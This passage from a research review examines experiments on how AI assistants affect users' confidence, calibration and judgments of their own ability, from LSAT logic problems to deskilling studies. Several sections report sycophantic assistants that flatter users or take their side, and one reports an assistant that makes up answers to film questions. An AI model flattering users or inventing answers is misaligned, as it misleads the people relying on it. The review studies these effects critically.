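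Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show a difference between approval and criticism, but not how much of it came from approval making people surer of themselves. The forum's verdict suggests that participants who received approval moved in the wrong direction in the imagined disputes, but nobody knows who was right in the real ones.

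These experiments also suggest that the model's main assumption often holds. People can evidently know that an adviser is a machine without recognizing that it takes their side. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI rather than a person made them trust it less, but the reply changed their view of the dispute just as much. Many described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people saw validating chatbots as unbiased and questioning ones as highly biased.

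### Sycophantic advice that moderates decisions

The largest test of ordinary advice had the opposite result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included dividing money between savings and shares, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an assistant for up to four minutes or got no advice before deciding.

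The assistant was clearly sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning. Even so, its advice brought people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap between them without advice. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had expected such advice to push these people further apart. When the assistant was instructed to be more supportive, 77% of the considerations favoured the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as without advice. Sycophancy therefore pulled people towards their initial leanings, but the useful information in the advice was enough to offset this.

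The ordinary assistant also made answers 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. People became more confident in their decisions. Some of that confidence was justified, but the two results are on different scales, so they don't show whether confidence rose too much. There was no sign that people became more certain that the right decision lay on the side they had first favoured.

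Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect assistants to take their side and correct for it. If so, the model's main assumption fails for people who know these products well. In support of this, advice narrowed the gap between opposite-leaning people more among those who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. The slant also did harm mainly when it was stronger than usual, as one would expect if people correct for the usual amount. This evidence is indirect, since frequent users differ from others in many ways and nobody asked participants how much slant they expected.

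This is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' participants, who called flattering chatbots objective. People may correct for slant without being able to describe it, or they may be more sceptical about a savings decision than about a quarrel in which they want to be right. The amount of independent information probably matters too. In the guessing game, the default assistant seems to have offered little that conflicted with people's guesses, while more than a third of the considerations in Conlon and Schwardmann's conversations went against the user.

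Their result also probably isn't due to an unusually frank assistant. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, and nearly three quarters were less sycophantic than the assistant in the experiment. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, and sycophancy did not trend upward after 2024.

Naveed and Fain found little difference in how more and less sycophantic assistants affected users' confidence. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one that put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one, a strongly sycophantic one, and one with no special instructions. Each person discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, averaging 3.4 exchanges per question. Confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the average rise did not differ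 significantly between versions (p = 0.298). Everyone talked to an assistant, so the rise could have come from spending a few minutes on the question.

Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model, which had no special instructions. The adjusted odds of a fall were about five times as high, but the estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.9 to 13.6), and the overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version (9.7%) than with the ordinary model, which would be unexpected if agreement protects confidence. With about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on average confidence. Because the questions had no correct answers, a fall in confidence could be an improvement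 or a loss.

### From opinions to self-assessment

Apart from the trait ratings in Rathje's, all of these experiments measured how sure people were about something other than their own ability. A person can be too sure of an opinion and still judge her own ability accurately. For example, an accountant who is wrongly certain of what one tax rule means may still predict her score on a broad test quite well.

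The model can be applied to ability if the hypothesis is "I am good at tax law" and the examples come from the accountant's own work. It then distinguishes agreement from praise, which are both called "sycophancy". An assistant that agrees with its users will confirm the self-doubt of those who think they are bad at something, as well as the confidence of those who think they are good, so users' opinions of their own ability spread apart while the average stays the same. An assistant that praises everyone picks examples as if every user were good, so the average rises whether or not they are. With the numbers used earlier, it would rise from 60% to 74% after one example. A study that compares only average self-ratings could therefore detect the effect of praise but miss the effect of agreement.

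*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, proposes that compliments first raise people's belief in their abilities and that repeated, excessive ones lead to "overconfidence and unrealistic self-assessments". Some users do receive a lot of praise. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, for instance by comparing an idea to intellectual property worth billions. Those logs come from extreme cases, so they are weak evidence of how much praise most users receive.

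The best evidence on repetition does not support the prediction so far. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. At the end, the sycophantic group did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person than the neutral group did. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.263), which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.17. The two groups also did not differ in intellectual humility. The sycophantic group rated themselves slightly higher relative to specific people they knew, but this could be chance (p = 0.080).

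People felt about as sure of their views after talking to the sycophantic version as after talking to the neutral one, and their certainty stayed level or declined slightly over the sessions. Among the session measures, only people's sense that the assistant understood them grew.

This makes it unlikely that three weeks of flattery has a large effect on general self-ratings, at least in conversations of this kind. It doesn't directly contradict Rathje and colleagues, because the conversation topics and comparisons were different. The rise in self-ratings they found after a political chat may also have been a brief change of mood. But the assistant in the three-week study had few occasions to praise participants' skill, because they mostly discussed questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. It also kept no memory between conversations, so it had no record of their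 work to praise.

The other experiments exposed people to an assistant for minutes at a time, and none of the studies asked people to predict a test score and then gave them the test. Naveed and Fain came close in a second experiment, in which 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback on each from one of the four assistants, and revised them. Another model graded the drafts from 0 to 5. The final grades did not differ significantly between assistants, so flattery did no detectable harm to the writing. The experiment could also have tested whether flattery harmed self-assessment if the writers had estimated their own grades before and after the feedback, and again for a new email written alone.

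## Confidence and accuracy while an assistant is in use: single-session experiments

People usually overestimate how well they have just done with an assistant's help. People who work alone usually do too, and in the best-known experiment to include both groups, both overestimated by about the same amount.

### Law-school logic problems with ChatGPT

*AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes and colleagues, *Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with a ChatGPT window (running GPT-4o) beside the questions. They had to send ChatGPT at least one prompt per problem, and they rated their confidence in each answer on a slider from "unsure" to "certain".

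The ChatGPT users got 13.0 problems right on average, compared with 9.5 for the roughly 3,500 people in Jansen and colleagues' logic study, who worked on the same problems without help. But the ChatGPT users thought they had got 16.5 right, an overestimate of 3.5, which Fernandes and colleagues round up to four.

The second experiment, which had 452 participants after exclusions, added a group without ChatGPT. Everyone could earn £0.50 for accurately estimating their own score.

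| | With ChatGPT | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 245 | 207 |
| Average score (out of 20) | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and estimates by 3.5, so the overestimate stayed about the same. Metacognitive sensitivity was also about the same, and poor in both groups (an area of 0.5 means no sensitivity). If the slider can be read as a percentage, the calibration gap on individual answers was smaller with ChatGPT, at roughly +18 points compared with +27 without it.

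Fernandes and colleagues recruited 250 people for each group but excluded 43 from the group without ChatGPT and only 5 from the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. This weakens the comparison because nobody knows how well the fast finishers would have judged their own scores, so excluding them could have moved the result in either direction. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that ChatGPT made people overestimate their scores more than they would have without it.

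### Judging oneself or judging the assistant

The two groups also answered different questions. The ChatGPT group estimated how many problems they had solved "using the AI", which is a judgment of assisted performance. In the first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues also asked about the assistant and about unaided ability, both before and after the test.

| Number right out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
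| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Without ChatGPT | 11.6 | 11.6 | Not tested |

People overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four questions, slightly more than they overestimated their joint score with it. The two errors are probably related. 59% said they had relied heavily on ChatGPT, often pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who does this and thinks ChatGPT is nearly always right will also think her own score is nearly perfect.

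The ChatGPT users' opinion of what they could do alone did not change. It was probably about two questions too high, since Jansen and colleagues' participants averaged 9.5, but that is smaller than the 3.9-question error of the people who took the test alone in the second experiment. Users also thought ChatGPT had added 4.9 questions to their score, while the comparison with Jansen and colleagues' participants suggests it added about 3.5. These comparisons are rough, because they cross experiments and nobody tested the ChatGPT users without ChatGPT. If the accountant responded to her assistant in the same way, she would overrate the advice she sends to clients, but her opinion of her own ability would stay the same.

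### Whether the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the Dunning-Kruger effect "ceased to exist" among ChatGPT users. On the usual chart it is still there. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group got 10.8 right and overestimated by 4.5, while the highest-scoring group got 16 and overestimated by 1.7. The claim rests on a statistical model that tries to separate skill from luck:

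chance of a right answer = Φ(skill)

expected share right = Φ((skill + bias) / noise)

Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve, so 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%. If noise is above 1, people's estimates rise too slowly with their skill and bunch towards the middle. Fernandes and colleagues say that a Dunning-Kruger effect exists when bias is above 0 and noise is above 1. They estimated noise at 1.78 for Jansen and colleagues' participants and 1.01 for the ChatGPT users (95% interval 0.84 to 1.19). In the second experiment, noise was 1.53 without ChatGPT and 1.13 with it (0.93 to 1.36). This second comparison is less decisive because the ChatGPT group's interval includes values consistent with a moderate effect.

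This definition of the Dunning-Kruger effect is narrower than the usual one. With the first experiment's figures for ChatGPT users (bias 0.45, noise 1.01), a person with a 30% chance of getting each question right expects to get 47% right, and a person with an 80% chance expects 90%. The weaker person overestimates by 17 percentage points and the stronger one by 10, but this is not a Dunning-Kruger effect under the model's definition.

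A second problem is that scores varied little among people who used ChatGPT. More than half of the users in the first experiment scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. The "top quarter" was 22 people who all scored 16. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of scores was 2.4 with ChatGPT and 3.6 without. From these figures, a standard approximation (Kuder-Richardson formula 21) gives a test reliability of about 0.27 with ChatGPT and 0.64 without.

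Lower reliability would make the Dunning-Kruger effect look stronger on an uncorrected chart, so it could explain the effect's disappearance only through the correction for luck. In the second experiment's ChatGPT group, the apparent overestimate fell by 0.56 questions for each extra question answered correctly. Under the formula in the discussion of regression to the mean, luck alone would produce that slope if reliability were 0.44. Some Dunning-Kruger effect would remain after the correction if reliability were higher than that, but not if it were lower.

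The 0.27 figure is probably too low. Both the approximation and Fernandes and colleagues' model assume that all the questions are equally hard, but they clearly weren't for people using ChatGPT. If every user in the first experiment had had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, about 11 of the 246 should have scored 17 or more by luck. None did, which suggests that GPT-4o kept missing the same few questions. If so, luck affected scores less than the model assumes, and the model's correction for it may have removed a real effect.

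It is also unclear what "skill" means in the ChatGPT group, because a low score could belong to a poor reasoner or to someone who overruled ChatGPT when it was right. Fernandes and colleagues concede that the assistant may have made people "equally skilled yet unaware" instead of removing the effect. Testing whether weak reasoners overrate their assisted work most would require a separate measure of participants' reasoning without the assistant.

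The finding about AI literacy has had even more attention. Users filled in a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, and those who claimed more technical knowledge overestimated their scores more. Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, calls this a "reversal" of the Dunning-Kruger effect. The correlation was 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second, so claimed technical knowledge accounted for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The questionnaire also relied on self-ratings, so people who like to rate themselves highly would do so on both measures. Those who claimed more technical knowledge scored no better on the problems. The people who performed best did not overestimate most, as they would have in a real reversal.

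### How a better model would change the gap

GPT-4o got 13.65 of the 20 problems right on average when Fernandes and colleagues ran it alone 100 times. The people who used it scored about the same. This makes the size of their overestimate depend heavily on which model they happened to have. Suppose that users of a better model also score about as well as it does alone, and still estimate 17.1:

| Problems the model solves | Users' estimate | Error |
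| --- | --- | --- |
| 13.65 | 17.1 | +3.5 |
| 17 | 17.1 | +0.1 |
| 19 | 17.1 | −1.9 |

If the model solved 19 of the problems, the same people with the same beliefs would underestimate themselves. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on problems like these. A repeat of the experiment today could therefore seem to show that assistants eliminate overconfidence, even though nobody's judgment would have improved. But confidence might rise along with the models' reputation, in which case some overconfidence would remain.

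The same calculation applies to any study of assisted performance. If a researcher follows accountants for a year and the company behind their assistant replaces the model twice, the researcher could find large changes in calibration caused entirely by the new models.

### Film questions chosen so that the advice was wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied the opposite case, an assistant that is almost never right. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in Bend It Like Beckham. Everyone could decline to answer, and some could consult an assistant, Step 3.5 Flash, which usually made up an answer because such details rarely appear in text online. From the second experiment on, people saw answers the researchers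 had saved in advance.

| Experiment | Payment | "I don't know", without → with advice | Correct, without → with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | None | 36% → 6% | |
| 1b | None | 44% → 3% | |
| 2 | None | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Per answer | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Per answer, with reminders | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | None | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
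| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Per answer, with reminders | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the unpaid groups in experiments 2 to 4, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. People with advice answered more questions but got fewer right in total, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped.

Only experiment 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. With payment, confidence averaged 37.7 without advice and 73.5 with it. When there was no payment, it averaged 29.6 without advice and 75.9 with it, so the calibration gap went from about +2 to +66. These gaps are approximate because people also rated their confidence after declining to answer, and it isn't obvious what 80% confidence in "I don't know" would mean.

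In the paid groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Payment made them ask for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4 in experiment 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in experiment 3). It also made people with advice more accurate, but still much less accurate than people without it. In experiment 2, the figures imply an average loss of about 38 cents with advice and 8 cents without. Payment had only a small effect on how often people said "I don't know", and the effect was about the same with and without advice. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted an increase mainly among people without advice.

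They suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but their data can be explained without a lower threshold. The payment rule made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, and people with advice put that chance at about 74%, so they were right to answer given what they believed. In Koriat and Goldsmith's terms, the failure may lie in monitoring (judging how likely an answer is to be correct) and not in control (deciding whether that is likely enough to report it). Comparing how often people with and without advice decline to answer at the same level of confidence would distinguish the two.

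Relying on the advice could have been a sensible decision even though it led to wrong answers. Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that the wrong advice rules out sensible delegation as an explanation, but participants got no feedback on their answers and had no easy way of knowing that the advice was wrong. People used to assistants that answer most factual questions correctly could reasonably expect the same here. If the advice had been right 90% of the time, a confidence of 76 would have been too low. When the researchers tried the questions on three newer models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest one but were often correct on the others. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether people say "I don't know" as rarely when the advice is usually correct.

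Experiments that mix good and bad advice give a more typical picture. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* tested workplace decisions and found that average confidence was 63% both when the advice was correct and when it was wrong but confidently worded. Accuracy was 53% with correct advice and 40% with confidently worded wrong advice, so the gap between confidence and accuracy roughly doubled, from +11 to +22 points. When wrong advice sounded unsure, confidence was 56% and the gap was +11. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the wording may not be the cause. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned explanations to 111 medical students. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

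### Help that lowers confidence or leaves it unchanged

Assistants can make people underconfident as well as overconfident. Cheatle and Banks (2026), in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate*, gave people diagnostic problems with different amounts of help. People who had no help were the best calibrated. Those who handed over only the judgment became overconfident, while those who also handed over remembering the information became underconfident. Memory support may have improved people's answers more than they noticed, which would make them underconfident even if they felt no less sure than before. Or people who did very little of the work may have had less reason to trust the result.

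Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, show that the link between confidence and performance can depend on whether people choose to get help. In their first experiment, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask for a ready-made plan from GPT-4. They asked for it 81% of the time, more often when they felt unsure. GPT-4 then scored their plans by how many steps of a model answer they included. Among people who asked for advice, those who had felt more confident beforehand wrote slightly less complete plans. More confident people who declined advice wrote slightly more complete plans, though that trend could easily be due to chance. Colombatto and colleagues took these results as a sign that advice disrupts calibration.

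A simpler explanation is that the weaker link between confidence and score in the first experiment may have come from who asked for advice and how they used it. Confident people who asked for the advice copied less of it, and because it was very detailed, copying less meant a lower score. In the second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to see advice or not on the middle two of the four events. More confident people now wrote more complete plans overall, and advice did not significantly change this relationship (p = 0.154).

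Compared with having no advice, seeing advice made people who started out unsure more confident in their own planning and people who started out sure less confident. It made no difference for those who started with average confidence. Colombatto and colleagues also conclude, more broadly than these results support, that seeing advice increased people's confidence. On the last event, which everyone planned without advice, the advice and no-advice groups began equally confident.

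In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 regular or recent users of AI assistants write an argumentative essay in up to 30 minutes with GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, the writers rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete the task on their own (their self-efficacy) and how much they trusted the assistant. As they worked, self-efficacy generally fell and trust rose. Writers who lost confidence more often asked the assistant to edit their text directly, while those whose confidence fell and then recovered more often asked for feedback. Writers whose confidence stayed stable had written more of the final text themselves and felt more like its authors.

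Asking for edits may have lowered writers' confidence, or writers who were already struggling may have asked for more edits. Park and colleagues had no group that wrote without an assistant, so tiredness or a hard essay question could also explain the decline in confidence. Nobody wrote a second essay alone, so it is impossible to tell whether the writers' judgments of their own ability were becoming more or less accurate.

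As with the logic problems, a session with an assistant either lowered people's estimates of what they could do on their own or left those estimates unchanged. The large increases in confidence were in answers that the assistant had supplied.

### Which explanations have been tested

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people misjudge their results while using an assistant. They may find fluent, confident answers convincing. They may put in less effort and so miss signs that something is wrong. Or they may take credit for the assistant's work.

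The evidence for fluency is the most direct, because experimenters have changed how the assistant expresses itself. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues mentioned at the beginning, longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without helping them spot the wrong ones. Koch describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that the AI expressed. Feedback reduced this effect but did not remove it. But Koch also cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations improved people's self-monitoring when they showed how the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own.

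The closest test of whether effort matters is Yan (2026), *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*. Yan randomly assigned trainee teachers in China either to record their own answer before seeing an AI recommendation or to see the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, those who answered first had nearly twice the odds of a correct final answer and about 60% lower odds of repeating the recommendation in full. When the recommendation was correct, the order made no significant difference to accuracy.

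Answering first takes some effort, gives people something to compare the recommendation with, and gives them a position to defend. Yan did not measure any of these separately. People can also get more answers right without judging their answers more accurately. Cheatle and Banks varied how much of the work people handed over. The people who handed over the most were underconfident, which does not fit a simple rule that less effort means more confidence.

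The logic problems offer only hints about whether effort affects how well people judge their performance. According to Aalto University, most users rarely sent more than one prompt per question, which might have left them with little basis for judging the answers. Yet the 53 people who said they used ChatGPT only to check their own answers overestimated their scores by an average of 5.5 questions, compared with 3.8 for those who relied on it heavily. This comparison deserves little weight because people chose their own approach and the averages reported for each approach are inconsistent with the overall average.

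None of these experiments manipulated whether people took credit for the assistant's work. Ward's findings about search engines make it plausible that people mistake outside knowledge for their own, but the ChatGPT users in the logic experiment gave the assistant too much credit. They also had its window open beside every question, which would make its contribution hard to forget. Someone who has spent an hour revising a draft with an assistant may find it much harder to say which ideas were their own. A researcher could test the effect of this confusion by having two groups write a report with the same assistant, showing only one group which passages the assistant had written, and then asking everyone to predict how well they would do on a similar report alone.

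## What remains when the assistant is gone: withdrawal tests and studies over weeks and months

Several research groups have run withdrawal experiments, in which people work with an assistant and then without it, and a few have followed users for weeks or months. Detecting harm to self-assessment requires a test of unaided performance, people's own judgments of that performance, and a comparison group without AI. Most of these studies lack at least one of the three.

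### Fraction problems after the assistant disappears

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three experiments of about 15 minutes each. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. Roughly half had an assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of these problems, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. They also skipped more (20% against 11%).

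The size of this difference is doubtful because of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could meet this threshold by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The exclusions therefore removed the weakest members of the comparison group but left most of the weakest in the AI group. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the last three problems, the full groups would have averaged 55% for the AI group and 54% for the comparison group.

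Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in a second experiment with 667 people, using a short test beforehand to decide whom to leave out. The gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%, p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group got 76% right and the other group 89%. A few minutes with an assistant can evidently lower performance immediately afterwards. Nobody retested the participants later. Their pay did not depend on right answers, so some may just have been unwilling to do the work themselves after the assistant had been doing it for them.

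Participants did not predict their scores or rate their confidence. In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues expect "metacognitive decay", because people who never struggle with a problem alone don't learn what they are capable of. People skip questions partly because they doubt they can answer them, so the skipping is weak evidence of how participants judged themselves. The extra skipping in the AI group could mean that people thought less of their own ability, which is the opposite of overconfidence, or that they were impatient.

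### Asking people to predict their unaided score

Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) used similar problems in *Designing Against Deskilling*, but also asked participants to judge their own performance. 704 adults in the UK practised ten fraction problems and predicted how many of six new ones they would solve without help. They then solved the six problems alone and rated their confidence in each answer. One group practised without AI. Another had an assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the complete answer only on request. Three more groups had the same assistant plus feedback on how they were using it, points for relying on it less, or both.

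On the test, people who had practised with the plain assistant got 62% right and those who had practised without AI got 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in how far their predictions were from their scores, or in metacognitive sensitivity. This appears to be the most direct test so far of whether using an assistant makes people misjudge their unaided ability, and the result gives no sign that it does.

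But the experiment could have missed a modest effect. With about 140 people in each group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of a third of a standard deviation or more. The measure of sensitivity was even less precise. Maier and colleagues used the area under the ROC curve, which is calculated from pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Someone who gets four of six right provides only eight pairs, and someone who gets all six right or all six wrong provides none. Judging by the spread of scores, roughly a third of participants probably provided none.

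The conditions also favoured accurate self-assessment. Everyone saw the correct solution after each practice problem, and assistant users usually lack such prompt feedback. People with the assistant knew they would take a test without it. Many also hardly used it. In the group with the plain assistant, 31% never asked it anything and only 39% ever requested a complete answer, whereas 61% of the AI group in Liu and colleagues' second experiment said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. An accountant whose assistant drafts her advice all day is more like the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

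The feedback on AI use came after each problem and covered how people had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice. It roughly halved the odds of asking for a complete answer. It probably raised test scores, although the evidence is borderline (the 95% interval for the odds ratio is 0.98 to 2.33). It did not noticeably improve people's judgment of their own performance. This fits older research on calibration training, because the feedback described people's use of the assistant and never compared their confidence with their results.

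### Learning more without feeling more knowledgeable

Using an assistant can also improve what people can do without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned some students to sessions that allowed AI, and 68% of these students used it. AI access raised scores on an unaided test immediately afterwards by 6.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 56.3%, and scores on a new test a week later by 5.1 points. Each gain was 0.27 standard deviations. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules during the first test, but Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most about a third of the first gain.

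Students with AI did not form a correspondingly higher opinion of their own knowledge than students without it. On a scale from 0 to 10, students without AI rated their knowledge of the topic at 1.6 before studying and 4.8 afterwards. The ratings of students with AI rose by almost exactly the same amount, and the two groups still did not differ significantly a week later.

The students also estimated how many test questions they had answered correctly. On average, they estimated 37.5% without AI and 37.2% with it, but scored 51% overall. Both groups underestimated themselves, perhaps because they did not count lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test. Since the AI group scored about five points higher, it underestimated itself by about five points more. The paper is inconsistent about which of the two tests the students were estimating, but the comparison comes out the same way for both. If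 AI access affected self-assessment, it made students underestimate what they had learned slightly more.

Students with AI access also had a realistic idea of how much it had helped. On average, they thought it had raised their score by 3.8 points, close to the measured 5.1. Students without access thought it would have raised theirs by 25.2 points. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) in Turkish high schools, students who practised maths with GPT-4 later scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam without it than students who had practised alone. According to Maier and colleagues, the students who had used GPT-4, by contrast, did not recognise the decline.

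A student can fail to notice such a loss and still judge her ability accurately. Suppose she would have scored 13 out of 20 after ordinary practice but scores 11 after practising with GPT-4. If she predicts 11, her prediction is accurate, even if she has no idea that she could have done better because she never saw how she would have scored after ordinary practice. Bastani and colleagues' finding is a good reason to worry about how students choose to study, but it doesn't show that they overestimated their exam scores.

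Whether assistance raises or lowers unaided performance seems to depend on the task and on how people use the assistant. Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, which showed an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The estimates that showed losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner. They also cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with an AI assistant scored substantially worse on an unassisted test.

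In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) had 1,174 adults in Argentina solve a business problem with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Those who had used the assistant did no worse when they answered follow-up questions without it, and the less educated among them did slightly better (by 0.17 standard deviations). But the questions were about the same problem, so they did not test whether participants could solve a new one.

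Because these results are mixed, researchers studying self-assessment can't assume that assistant users have lost skill. People who don't notice a change in their skill can become overconfident if it has declined or underconfident if it has improved.

### Expected and measured time savings

People also misjudge how much time an assistant saves them. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people in total, using simple tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. In the second study, one sample predicted how long the tasks would take, and another, partly overlapping sample did them either alone or with GPT-4o.

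| Seconds per task | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 99.0 | 93.7 |
| With AI | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Saved by using AI | 55.7 | 7.5 |

On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower. The average prediction for working alone was close to the actual average, so nearly all of the error was in predicting times with the assistant. But the study compared only the averages of the two samples, not each person's prediction with their own time, so individuals could still have badly mispredicted their own times. The size of the error also depends on the product. Writing the prompt took 48.7 of the 86.2 seconds, so a quicker way of asking would shrink the error even if people's judgment didn't improve.

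The third study examined whether a little experience corrects these expectations, and it clearly did not. People who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had done the first two alone. They also agreed less that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes the misjudgment worse. But the effect is small, they measured it within minutes, and they acknowledge that people may simply have kept doing what they had just been doing.

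Longer experience may not help either. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers believed AI had sped up their work by about 20%, when it had slowed them down by 19%. The developers used earlier tools than today's, but their results show that people can finish real work with an assistant and still be wrong about whether it helped. Like the ChatGPT users who worked on law-school logic problems, they misjudged the assistant's contribution, which is weak evidence of how well they judged their own skill.

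### Four weeks of judging news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people for *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* and analysed the 67 who completed sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4 and passed attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the same items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

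Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy on that item by about 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items right after these conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and the whole decline came from fake items.

Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting change, because people had by then gone two weeks without using the study's chatbot. It fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, with a 95% interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so four weeks of use may have harmed people's skill considerably or not at all. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger decline measured after the conversations came at least partly from tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot.

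The study had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI. Participants may have become bored, or the items in the last session may have been harder, which could easily happen with only 49 items. Either would lower accuracy even if the chatbot had no effect.

Participants also rated their confidence in each judgment from 0 to 100, but the main results cover only accuracy. Rani and colleagues have released their data, so others could calculate the calibration gap for each week. Accuracy after the conversations fell by 15.3 points, so the gap grew by the same amount if confidence stayed level, and by less if people noticed that they were doing worse.

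The answer would be imprecise, because each person judged only a few new items per session. The interval for the change in the gap would probably be about as wide as the one for the change in accuracy, which spans 17 points. Anyone reanalyzing the data would also need a rule for confidence ratings below 50, since someone less than 50% confident that an item is real shouldn't have answered "real". They would also have to explain the paper's total of 4,536 judgments, because 67 people following the paper's schedule would have made about 2,700.

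Rani and colleagues also asked participants whether the AI had taught them to recognise false information. They classified 18 of the 67 as sceptical at first but later convinced that it had, and they argue that these people felt more skilled while their performance declined. However, the decline is an average for all 67, so these 18 may not have shared it. The classification is also doubtful, because the paper quotes the same participant, in the same words, as an example of both growing scepticism towards AI and growing dependence on it.

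### Six months at a German institute

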